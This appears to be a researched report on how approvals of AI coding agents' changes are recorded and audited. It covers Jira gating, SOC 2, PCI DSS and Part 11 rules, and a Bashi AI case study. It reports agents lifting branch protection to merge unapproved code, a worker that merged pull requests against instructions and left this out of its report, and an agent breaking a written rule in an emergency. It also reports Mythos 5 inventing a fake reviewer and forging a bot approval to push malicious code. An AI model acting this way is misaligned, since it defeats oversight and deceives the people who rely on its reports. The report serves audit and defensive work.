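Atlassian calls this deployment gating in Jira Service Management, its product for service teams. When a deployment reaches the gate, Jira's automation creates a change request, and the deployment can resume once someone approves the request, according to Atlassian's *Get started with Jira Service Management for admins*. An administrator chooses which ticket state allows the deployment.

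Jira then sends the deployment program one of the four statuses listed in Atlassian's *Deployment gating*. "Awaiting" means the ticket has not yet moved to a state that allows or prevents the deployment. "Allowed" and "prevented" mean it has moved to the corresponding state, and "invalid" can mean that someone set up the gate incorrectly. "Allowed" does not identify who moved the ticket or show whether they looked at the code.

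Sometimes nobody reviews a change because the company approved that type of change in advance. Atlassian says the records for these standard changes can be created, assessed for risk, approved and closed without manual input from the developer. Atlassian Community describes a similar setup for GitHub, where Jira automatically approves the request if the target environment doesn't require manual approval. An auditor who counts approved tickets therefore has to separate those a person approved from those that only matched a policy.

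ServiceNow documents a gate that resumes a paused GitHub workflow when the change request is approved. GitHub's log then shows the approver, the time and any comments. This is more informative than a status alone, but the approver's name comes from ServiceNow, so it is only as reliable as the controls on who can write approvals there.

### Open transitions and restricted approval steps

Everyone who works on a Jira ticket may be able to move it to a state called "approved". According to Atlassian Community, by default "approvals are not forced; anyone can click the transition buttons". A coding agent whose account can use those buttons can approve its own ticket. Administrators can limit a transition to certain users by adding conditions, as Joseph Chung Yin explained in reply to a forum question from beck (2022).

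Jira Service Management also offers an approval step, which lets only named people approve or decline a ticket. According to Atlassian's *Add an approval step to a workflow*, an administrator picks a state with at least two exits, one for approving and one for declining, then sets how many people must approve and which ticket field lists the approvers. The administrator can also exclude some people from approving.

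The restriction depends on who can edit that field. Atlassian's *Setting up approvals* tells users who need different approvers on a request to edit the field, so anyone with permission to edit it has some control over who may approve. *Configuring Jira Service Desk approvals*, Atlassian's documentation for an older server version, notes that additional transitions out of the approval state let service staff move the request forward. (Jira calls these staff "agents", but they are not AI agents.) A team that relies on an approval step therefore needs to check every transition out of the state.

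### What an agent can do with an integration account

Coding agents may work on tickets through an integration account, which a program uses to connect one system to another. Such an account often has broad permissions because it has to create tickets, fill in fields and update states. If those permissions include moving a ticket to an approved state or editing the approver field, the agent has some control over the approval of its own work.

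The ticket's history would show the integration account, which is more accurate than showing a developer who didn't move the ticket. But if several pipelines share the account, the history won't show which one moved it. A safer account can create tickets and read their state but cannot edit the approver field or make the transition that allows a deployment.

A rule against approving one's own requests may not help much here. Jira's automation creates the change request, so the recorded requester may be neither the agent that wrote the code nor the developer who directed it.

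### Approving the work and approving the build

In the payment example, the ticket asked for fewer failed payments. Someone could sensibly have approved that request before any code existed, but that approval would not have covered a retry limit of six. Sensiba, an audit firm, says the main purpose of a ticket system such as Jira is to track requests and potential changes, which comes before development. A deployment script that checks for "approved" on this kind of ticket treats permission to start the work as permission to release the result. The script in the example checked for "closed", which showed only that the pull request had merged.

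Deployment gating is more precise because it links each change request to a submitted deployment. The approval covers specific code only if that deployment is fixed to one commit or one build (the packaged program made from the code). If the pipeline fetches the latest code when it resumes, it may release commits that arrived while the ticket was awaiting approval. As with a "review passed" file, the ticket needs to name the commit or build, and the deployment program needs to check that it matches what is about to be released.

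### What three sets of rules require

Auditors and regulators do not all ask for the same thing when they ask for approval.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Does its text require a second person? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | Service companies that commission an audit of their controls | No, only a controlled process |
| PCI DSS, a security standard for payment cards | Organisations that handle payment card data | Yes for manual code review, but not explicitly for automated review |
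| 21 CFR Part 11, a US regulation | Organisations that keep electronic records required by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No, but each signature must belong to one individual |

### SOC 2 and the company's own controls

The startup that Manji describes was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on a service company's controls. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Criterion CC8.1 in AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve changes, among other steps, but does not specify who must do so.

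Each criterion comes with "points of focus", which describe its important characteristics. In the 2020 edition, those for CC8.1 include a process to authorise changes before development and a process to approve them before implementation. A single ticket state called "approved" could easily leave it unclear which of the two has happened.

The AICPA revised the points of focus in October 2022. According to *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, from the audit firm Wolf & Company, they now emphasise segregation (or separation) of duties, so that no one can approve or test their own work. The firm calls the revisions new requirements. Drata, which sells compliance software, disagrees in *Everything You Need to Know About the Revised Points of Focus*. It cites the AICPA's position that an examination need not assess whether a company addresses every point, and notes that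 the criteria themselves did not change. *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report*, from the audit firm Crowe, supports Drata's reading. A second approver is therefore expected but not strictly required, and a company without one may have to explain why.

A company can still set itself stricter rules. The auditor examines whether management's controls are suitable and whether they work. If the stated control requires a second engineer to approve every change, an agent's approvals through that engineer's account are evidence that the control failed. If the stated control lets an agent approve documentation changes, the auditor has to judge whether that is adequate for the company's risks.

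The AICPA has given auditors little guidance on judging approvals by AI. In an undated article, the audit firm Schellman wrote that the AICPA had no concrete requirements on AI yet. The AICPA proposed changes to its attestation standards in 2026, but *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, from the security company Bright Defense, reports that they do not revise the SOC 2 criteria. Bright Defense expects the changes could lead auditors to look more closely at the reliability of evidence. That would give auditors a reason to ask who can use the accounts that issue a company's approvals.

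### PCI DSS and the three people in a manual review

The online shop would come under the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS) if its payment function handled card data. Version 4.0.1 (PCI Security Standards Council, 2024) requires a review of bespoke and custom software before release to find and correct vulnerabilities. The review may be manual, automated or both.

In a manual review, the reviewer must know secure coding and review techniques and cannot be "the originating code author". Management must also review and approve the change, which under the standard means someone with formal accountability for release control who is neither the author nor the reviewer. A manual review therefore involves three people, so one required approval on GitHub is not enough unless the manager's approval is recorded elsewhere, such as in a ticket.

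These conditions do not apply to a purely automated review. The requirement does not mention language models, but a review by an agent would ordinarily count as automated. A company could then meet this requirement without a second person reading the code, provided the review could find vulnerabilities.

The standard still requires "documented change approval by authorized parties" for every change to a production system. The accompanying guidance says that approvers should have enough authority and knowledge to understand the change's impact, but the requirement does not bar the change's author from being an approver. The standard also separates roles between production and earlier environments, so that two people would have to collude to hide something. Small teams may use additional procedural controls instead of separating roles.

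The word "author" is hard to apply when an agent writes the code. On a literal reading, a developer who tells an agent what to build is not the author and may review the result. A separate agent account on GitHub creates the same gap. A cautious assessor might treat the developer as the author.

Assessors must interview staff as well as examine change records. If they asked about the change to the retry limit, the colleague named in the Reviewed-by trailer could tell them that no review had happened. Interviews are one of the few checks that can expose a forged sign-off when all the records are consistent, but they work only if the assessor asks about that change.

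The PCI Security Standards Council's guidance addresses approvals by AI more directly. Its *AI Principles* says that AI systems cannot accept responsibility and should not provide "management-level authorization or approvals". They may create, test and deploy software, but a person should oversee the process from end to end. An AI system should also have its own credentials, and the company should log the system's actions so that it can hold an individual responsible for them. An agent that approves changes through the team lead's login goes against several of these principles.

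The guidance lets AI contribute to an approval decision and act once a person has made it. For software patches, the person's authorisation may range from a blanket approval to a specific one for each system, depending on the risk. A patch can therefore have human approval even though no human looked at it. Jira's pre-approved changes work similarly, and a ticket is more useful to an auditor if it identifies the standing approval it relies on.

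The PCI Security Standards Council applies the same principle to compliance assessors. Its *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) allows AI to help them analyse data and review documents, but AI cannot be the assessor, and a human remains responsible for the report.

### Part 11 and signatures that belong to one person

Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), sets the conditions under which the FDA treats an electronic signature as equivalent to a handwritten one. It can apply to a drug manufacturer that signs its software changes electronically, if FDA rules require the company to keep records of those changes. It does not specify which records need a signature or how many people must sign.

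It is much stricter about signatures. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. The signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another record by ordinary means. A ticket with only the word "approved" would meet none of these conditions.

Each signature must also be "unique to one individual", and nobody else may reuse it. A signature that isn't biometric must have at least two components, such as a user ID and a password, and only its owner may use it. Companies must set up their controls so that anyone else could use it only if at least two people worked together. Part 11 requires two people only in this rule, which is meant to prevent impersonation, not to have a second person review the record.

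The text of Part 11 in force in August 2026 doesn't mention AI, but its signature rules largely rule out delegated approval. If a manager gives an agent the password and tells it to sign acceptable changes, the manager's consent does not make the agent the signature's owner. The manager could let the agent prepare the record and then sign it personally, but Part 11 would not ensure that the manager had read it. It does require companies to have written policies that hold people accountable for actions taken under their signatures.

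### The Kiro incident at Amazon

An incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, shows what can happen when a system doesn't require a second approval. In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* covered the Financial Times investigation that made the incident public in February 2026. According to the investigation, as described in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment".

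According to a repost of the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. In the December incident and one other, the engineers did not need a second person's approval before making changes, although they normally would have.

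Amazon disputed the account. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same problem could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected one service in one region, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

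The two accounts differ on whether the AI was to blame, but in both, the permissions were too broad. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that a second approval was missing. The new peer review requirement suggests that at least some production access had not required a second approval. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but this doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to.

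Nobody has reported a forged or self-issued approval in the Kiro case, so it is evidence about missing gates rather than false markers. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. That request goes to the person using the tool, so even if the engineer had seen it and agreed, only one person would have approved the deletion.

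## When two accounts are not two people

GitHub's rule against self-approval compares accounts without checking whether different people were using them. The most detailed evidence on what this means in practice comes from the London startup Bashi AI. Manji, its technical lead, compared GitHub's records of the 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026 with saved transcripts of the agent sessions behind them.

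### Three people and their agents

Bashi AI makes software that helps credit funds assess borrowers by reading their confidential financial documents. Prospective clients asked how the company protected those documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. As evidence that it controlled changes to its software, it chose to show that an account other than the author's had approved each one.

The engineering team had three members: Manji and two software engineers, who reviewed pull requests and also wrote code with agents. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in parallel. They had four roles:

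- An orchestrator session kept track of the work, wrote instructions for other sessions and ran the merges.
- A project-management session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals.
- Lane sessions each worked on one feature or task.
- Workers each carried out a single step for another session.

All these sessions used Manji's GitHub login, the "lead account", which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change branch protection. The engineers' sessions used the engineers' accounts, and no agent had its own account.

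GitHub's records alone would have greatly understated how much the agents did. Only 229 of the 786 pull requests had an explicit marker of an agent's work, such as a co-author trailer. Manji attributes another 428 to agents because they came from the lead account, which brings the total to 84% of the pull requests. Transcripts were available for 342 of those 428 and confirmed that a session had opened 330. The true share may be higher, because the engineers marked their agents' work inconsistently.

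### A test for each merge

Bashi's review rule covered two branches: main, and production, from which code goes straight to the live product. It required an approval from an account other than the author's and a pass on one required status check. To find out which merges had met both conditions, Manji applied the following test to GitHub's records. For each merged pull request, take the head commit at the time of the merge, then:

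1. Collect the approvals that accounts other than the author's gave before the merge. Leave out any that someone dismissed or that the same reviewer replaced with a later review.
2. If none of these approvals names the head commit, the merge fails.
3. Collect every run of the required check on the head commit that started before the merge. If there are none, the merge fails.
4. Take the run that started last. The merge passes if that run finished successfully before the merge, and fails otherwise.

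In Manji's example, an engineer's account opened a pull request of roughly median size, with 922 changed lines and agent trailers on its four commits. A script then added another commit to update the branch from main, and this became the head commit. An account other than the author's approved that commit, so the merge passes steps 1 and 2. The required check succeeded on the same commit, which satisfies steps 3 and 4, and the lead account merged the pull request 0.7 minutes later. If the only approval had been for an earlier commit, the merge would have failed at step 2.

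The merge passes, but the test does not establish who decided to approve the change or to merge it.

GitHub enforces the same two conditions on a protected branch, but the test checks them using the records of what happened, not the branch's settings. It can therefore find merges made while protection was off or on branches that protection never covered. Checking all 786 pull requests took only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company could run the test regularly.

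### The results by period

Bashi tightened its rule in stages. During the setup period, administrators could merge without an approval. The team started working under the rule on 28 September, but agents suspended it for some merges until 3 October, after which it stayed on. The table leaves out 63 pull requests from a bot that updates dependencies.

| Period | Merges | Approval of the head commit | Passing check on the head commit | Both |
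|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

Most setup merges failed because they lacked an approval, not because of the tests. Of these, 264 had no prior approval from another account, and another 22 had approval only for an earlier version.

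All 263 merges into main during the enforced period passed. An auditor who checked only this would have concluded that the review rule always worked. Manji then checked whose approval each merge had depended on.

| Account that gave the valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The lead account | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
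| Only the lead account | An engineer's, with agent markers | 57 |
| Only the lead account | An engineer's, without agent markers | 14 |

For the 71 merges in the last two rows, 27% of the total, an agent session submitted the only valid approval. From 28 September onward, when the team was working under the rule, agent sessions submitted every approval that the lead account gave to the engineers' work, covering 86 pull requests.

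Manji established this by searching the transcripts for approval commands and matching each to a GitHub event. A hand check of 15 randomly chosen matches found no errors. In 57 of 88 cases, the session used a script that submitted the approval only if every check on the head commit had passed. The script didn't examine the code, so any judgement of its quality had to come from the session's earlier review or from Manji.

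### Why the 71 merges are not 71 missing decisions

A person may have made the decision on some of these 71 merges. Some of the lead account's approvals conveyed Manji's own decision, and others conveyed the decision of a session told to review the change critically, but no record shows which were which. The transcripts contain the sessions' reviews but don't show whether Manji also read the code.

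The lead account's approvals were delegated rather than forged, but nobody can now work out how many of the decisions were Manji's. Each of the 71 pull requests came from an engineer's account, and that engineer may have read the change closely or hardly at all. Some of these merges may therefore have had two careful human readers, and others none.

The other 192 merges cannot serve as a comparison group of purely human reviews either, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers and one engineer reported using agents to prepare reviews. However, in 185 of these merges, Manji's sessions had opened the pull request and an account that those sessions did not use approved it. That is closer to separation of duties than an approval from the lead account, which Manji's sessions controlled.

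By 16 October, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production, where Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to look. The auditor would probably treat the approvals as Manji's own, so the company plans to disclose the arrangement in its system description.

### Agents that switched the rule off

The lead account could change branch protection, so every session that used it could too. At 12:59 UTC on 25 September, a session extended the review rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it. That session and its workers merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule at 16:19. None of the ten pull requests merged that day had an approval.

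On 29 September, a script reduced the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From the next day, during urgent security fixes, scripts exempted administrators from the rule just before each merge and ended the exemption just after. The team had recorded this as an emergency change. In all, 17 merges into main or production broke the rule during the transition period. Thirteen of them received approval afterwards, and four never did.

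An auditor could find these merges, unlike the 71, by comparing the times of approvals and merges. GitHub's settings page would have helped less because it shows only the current rules, and an auditor who opened it between two merges would probably have found the rule in force. On the company's GitHub plan, Manji couldn't retrieve the log of past settings changes and had to reconstruct them from the transcripts and the team's own change log.

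Every protection change in the transcripts came from a session, although the transcripts would not show changes made on GitHub's website. Emergency procedures are normal in running software, and Manji notes that auditors treat approval after the fact differently from no approval at all, but here the account subject to the rule could also suspend it.

### Failed tests recorded as passes

On 1 October, while the rule was suspended, the merge script was the only safeguard left against merging code that had failed its tests. After someone reran a failed job, the script read GitHub's combined status, which leaves out GitHub Actions results. It therefore treated four pull requests as passing and merged them. Three had failed the required check, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge.

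The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day, so the four changes may well have been harmless. But the change log listed all four as passing, which would have misled anyone relying on it. The team then changed the script to read the required check directly. Once protection was back on, GitHub could also block a merge that the script had wrongly allowed.

### Seven merges in 58 seconds

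Bashi's agents often built large changes as a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each starts from the branch of the one below. On 14 October, a redesign of the product's interface was a stack of eight pull requests, and only the bottom one was due to merge directly into main. One engineer's account approved all eight within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters.

The orchestrator session planned to combine the upper seven pull requests with the bottom one and merge the result into main after a final review. It merged the seven from the top down with a single command, in 58 seconds. Each merge gave the pull request below it a new head commit, so when that pull request was merged in turn, its approval was for an older version and the tests had not run on the new one. Six of the seven merges fail Manji's test for this reason. The required checks on those six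 versions started about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed.

The merges broke no rule, because branch protection covered only main and production. When the combined change of 1,325 lines in 56 files reached the bottom pull request, GitHub cancelled that pull request's earlier approval. The engineer approved the new version, the required check passed and the lead account merged it into main 14 seconds later.

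Integrating a stack on working branches and requiring approval only for the combined change is reasonable. However, the history attributes seven merges to a technical lead who did not carry them out, and six of them appear with approvals for earlier versions. It also doesn't show whether the engineer examined the combined change as closely as the eight separate reviews might suggest. A person could have merged the stack just as quickly by running the same command.

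On protected branches, GitHub cancelled outdated approvals as intended. Between 28 September and 16 October, it cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of the 332 pull requests that did not come from the bot. All but one of the 84 received a new approval before merging. GitHub cancelled 29 of the 106 approvals only because someone had brought the branch up to date with main.

### Corrections that existed only as text

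On 19 August, Manji started a worker to do research, with explicit instructions to report back and take no action. The worker instead merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. It left this out of its report, and Manji learned of it from a routine query.

The team responded to mistakes like this by writing standing rules in files for later sessions to read. Of 45 such corrections written between 21 September and 8 October, 35 existed only as text. Software fully enforced three and partly enforced seven. The exact split is uncertain because a model helped sort the corrections and nobody independently repeated the sorting. Still, most of them clearly depended on a session reading the file and following it.

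A small experiment on the developer blog Karakun tested whether Claude Code would follow a written rule in an emergency. The developer had been letting the agent upload changes with the developer's own login when it accidentally deleted every file from the main branches of two personal projects, which it later restored. The developer then added a rule that changes must go through a pull request. The agent followed the rule for a routine task, but when told that the live system was down and the team was blocked, it uploaded its fix straight to main in two of seven runs. The fixes were correct, but the agent had decided for itself that an emergency justified an exception.

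The developer next installed a program that blocks agents from uploading to main. In 18 more runs of the emergency, nothing reached main. The agent could have set the program's override, so the override was also an approval marker. In 12 of the 18 runs, the developer tested whether the agent would use it. The agent never did, even in the runs where the instructions gave it the developer's "full authority". So agents sometimes respect a marker reserved for a person, though 12 runs by one agent are too few to rely on.

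The same developer points out that protecting the main branch would also block their own direct uploads, because the agent uses the same login, so "the server sees me".

### What the two engineers reported

Manji asked both engineers how they reviewed agents' work. They rated three statements from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning stronger agreement.

| Statement, in short | First engineer | Second engineer |
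|---|---|---|
| I read and understand every changed line | 3 | 4 |
| Reviewing agents' work takes as much effort as reviewing a colleague's | 3 | 4 |
| I know when an agent prepared a pull request that came from a person's account | 2 | 3 |

The first engineer uses agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings, edits the draft and decides whether to approve. This adds a human decision that may have been missing from some of the lead account's approvals, but GitHub stores both kinds of approval the same way. An engineer who mainly checks what an agent found may also miss whatever the agent missed.

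Both engineers thought reviews were most useful when the reviewer compared a change with something outside it, such as real data or extreme values. In one case, the first engineer ran a new test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the official test run. Re-approving an unchanged pull request after a branch update took "close to zero effort".

An approval record can leave out a reviewer's conditions. On 16 October, the first engineer approved two pull requests written by agents on the condition that someone fix a figure that could otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals. The lead account merged both pull requests without the fix. Manji recommends requesting changes instead of approving with a condition, because a request for changes blocks the merge.

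### Remedies, mostly untested

Manji proposes eight measures. Only one was in regular use during the study.

| Measure | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Give each agent role its own identity, count only people's approvals, and let only people change protection | Untested |
| Require someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest version | Untested |
| Put the session's identifier in every review and merge message | Untested |
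| Decide which branches the gate covers, and protect working branches if their merges must carry evidence | Untested |
| Make merge scripts read the required check on the head commit | In use |
| Run the merge test on a schedule | Manji ran it once, for the study |
| Log each protection change, who or what made it, and why | Untested |
| Ask reviewers periodically what they read and what they rely on | Manji surveyed the engineers once |

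The first measure addresses the 71 merges most directly, but it would use up some of the time Manji saved by delegating. If only people's approvals had counted, Manji or an engineer would have had to approve the 86 pull requests personally, about 32 a week. A personal approval would still not prove that anyone had read the code, so Manji also advises teams to write down what an approval is supposed to mean.

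The session identifiers are weaker evidence, because a session that writes its own identifier could write a different one. The same applies to a note attributing the decision to a person. Manji argues that such a note counts only if the person writes it through a channel that no agent can use.

Three days after the study ended, agents were still using the lead account, and the working branches were still unprotected. The company planned to adopt the first four measures before its audit.

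### How far to trust the study

Manji, who carried out the study, also ran the system, directed the agents, could change the protection settings, chose which incidents to record and managed both engineers who answered the survey. Claude helped analyse the data and write the paper. No auditor has assessed the evidence, and the company is keeping the transcripts private but plans to release the scripts for the merge test.

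The results are unflattering to the company, so deliberate exaggeration of its controls is less of a concern. Less interesting or more embarrassing incidents may still be missing. The count of 263 passing merges is the easiest result to check, because an engineer with access to the repository could rerun the test. The claim that sessions submitted all the lead account's approvals depends on transcripts from Manji's computer.

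The enforced period lasted two weeks at one company with three engineers, so the 27% is not an estimate of how common delegated approval is elsewhere. But the study does show that a team can pass a strict test of its approval records and still be unable to say who made the decisions.

### An agent that invented a second reviewer

At Bashi, each account belonged to a real person, even if that person had not read the change. In July 2026, an agent created a second account for a fictitious person and used it to vouch for its own harmful pull request. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the original source for this case.

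AISI was testing how well AI models could attack a simulated computer network. It asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data. In the most serious run, the agent wrongly concluded that a real open-source project was connected to the task and opened a pull request containing malicious code, which it described as a fix for a crash.

A member of the public warned in the discussion that the code was malicious. The agent denied it, then commented from a second account, posing as a user of the software who had reviewed the changes and found nothing wrong. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes a diagram from AISI's technical report in which the first account thanks the second for its "independent verification". According to a summary of the model's reasoning, the model timed the comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

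The agent also forged a sign-off in the strict sense. It left other AI agents a message that appeared to come from a bot and said the pull request had been approved and was waiting to merge.

The second account had some effect. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the person who gave the warning did not realise an AI was behind both accounts, and began to doubt his conclusion when they replied. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the project's maintainer closed the pull request. AISI found no evidence of harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on people's vigilance rather than on a technical barrier.

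Some technical barriers helped. WorkOS's *An agent invented a reviewer to get its pull request merged* (2026) notes that GitHub's hold on first-time contributors kept the project's tests from running on the code. WorkOS, which sells tools for detecting fake accounts, also argues that a two-approver rule gives little protection if anyone can register a convincing second user. This is true where any new account can approve, but on GitHub an invented user has no write permission until someone grants it. The fake reviewer could therefore pressure the maintainer but not supply a required approval.

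### How much the case says about other agents

AISI had created unusual conditions by deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that no permitted solution existed, although it sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions. Nobody had told it to deceive people or specifically told it not to.

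AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Most of these actions were part of one sustained episode. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included actions that affected real people or organisations. Few of these involved anything like an invented reviewer, so the figures do not measure how often that behaviour occurs.

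It is also unclear whether the agent knew that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its belief that it was in a test is therefore a weak excuse. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

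Results for later models are mixed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that Anthropic's newer models began the same attack far less often in replays. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two of its predecessors, and that these attacks included creating fake identities. AISI (2026) has since tightened its test environments, on the principle that they must prevent harm even when a model behaves unexpectedly.

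### Authorised delegation and deception

The agent in AISI's test tried to make one party look like two by using a fake reviewer. Nobody at Bashi set out to mislead anyone. Manji had authorised the sessions to use the lead account, and the company intends to tell its auditor about the arrangement. But the sessions' approvals had more effect on a gate than the fake reviewer's endorsement, because the lead account had the necessary permission and the fake reviewer did not. Bashi's branch protection accepted the sessions' approvals on all 71 merges.

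The two cases therefore call for different precautions. A project can protect itself against invented reviewers by checking who is behind an account before giving it write permission, and by ignoring strangers' endorsements when it judges a change. These precautions would not have helped Bashi, where all three accounts belonged to known employees. Bashi needs to keep the credentials that can approve a change away from its agents, or state openly that agents may approve changes.

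In both cases, investigators needed the agents' transcripts to tell who had done what. AISI had the transcripts of its own tests, but the project's maintainer had only the comments on GitHub. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji could not trace the sessions behind merges before 14 September. A company that expects to explain an approval to an auditor a year later has to save the transcripts elsewhere.

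## Review by agents in place of people

At Bashi, agents approved changes under a person's name. Other teams openly let agents review each other's work without requiring a person to look at it. Public repositories give some idea of how common this is, but estimates depend on what counts as a review and whose account the agent used.

### How often agents' changes merge without human review

Two studies from May 2026 use AIDev, one of the datasets Soualhi and Suleiman used. Each starts from about 33,600 pull requests, mostly from mid-2025, that five agents made in popular GitHub projects.

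*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) classifies 29,585 merged or closed pull requests by who started the work and who approved it. It counts the account behind the first commit as the "initiator" and the account that performed the merge as the "approver", whether or not that account submitted a review. By this measure, people approved nearly all merges, and bot accounts performed only 54 (0.24%). A person had reviewed 33 of those 54 changes before the bot merged them, and the other 21 have no recorded review. Chung and Hassan treat the 21 as an upper bound on merges that agents made on their own authority, because a person may have set up automatic merging in advance.

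That bound covers only agents with their own accounts. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex open pull requests under the developer's account, and that Cursor usually does too. OpenAI's tools supplied 70% of the sample, and the study counts people as initiating nearly all of that work. If an agent merged a change through the developer's account, the study would count that as human approval too, and it would have counted the merges by Manji's sessions the same way.

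The tools also differed in how often their pull requests entered a review phase. Copilot's did 90.3% of the time, while 76.5% of those from OpenAI's tools went straight to an outcome. The phase begins as soon as someone requests a review, so a pull request can enter it without ever being reviewed. When Chung and Hassan compared tools within the same 34 projects, part of the difference reversed, which suggests that some of the difference reflects the projects' rules.

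*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted review comments on pull requests, including those that nobody merged. It also compared agents' and people's pull requests in projects that had both.

| Who reviewed | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, shared projects | People's pull requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
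| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and agents | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

People took part in reviewing only 16% of the agents' pull requests overall, but in the shared projects they took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and about the same share of people's. The low overall figure therefore seems to depend more on which projects use agents than on how maintainers treat an agent's change.

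The comments differed more. On agents' pull requests in the shared projects, 26% of people's comments gave an agent an instruction, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. The remaining comments ranged from detailed criticism to "lgtm" and "thanks". Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if someone approved it, so the 61% can include pull requests that someone looked at before they were merged.

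The rate of human review may also have changed since mid-2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed a different set of repositories over time and found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for people's pull requests. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's therefore depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research that found the opposite trend, with individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time.

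People merge their own work without approval too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, compared agents' and people's pull requests in five repositories. People's pull requests without a third party's approval merged 61% of the time, usually because the author merged them. Agents' pull requests without such approval, almost all of them from Devin, merged 12% of the time. In the crewAI project, the same deletion merged under a person's name but stalled at the approval stage under a bot's. An agent with its own account may therefore face more scrutiny than one that uses a maintainer's, even when the code is identical.

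### An OpenAI team's agent-to-agent reviews

One OpenAI team has made human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the team's internal product, for which Codex wrote all the code, starting in August 2025. In five months, three engineers directed agents that produced about 1,500 pull requests and roughly a million lines of code.

An engineer describes a task and Codex opens a pull request. The team instructs Codex to review its own changes, then request reviews from other agents, some on the same computer and others in the cloud. Codex responds to the comments and repeats the cycle until every agent reviewer is satisfied. People may review the change but don't have to. Few gates can block a merge, and agents often merge their own pull requests.

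Lopopolo argues that when agents produce code faster than people can read it, fixing a mistake is less of a burden than waiting for a review. He says that not waiting would be irresponsible in a slower project. The argument suits an internal product better than a payment function, because a team can correct code more easily than it can undo thousands of duplicate charges.

Engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up the agents' poor code, until the team wrote its standards into the repository and had Codex look for departures from them. Lopopolo reports hundreds of internal users but no defect rate, and doesn't know how coherent the design will remain over several years. He warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment in tools. The article describes one team's practice in February 2026, not a policy for all of OpenAI.

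### How Anthropic's practice changed during 2026

Anthropic launched its Code Review agent on 9 March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts extremely efficient but pricey code checking tool for developers* (2026). Anthropic said at the time that the agent would not approve pull requests. The agent raised the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive review comments from 16% to 54%.

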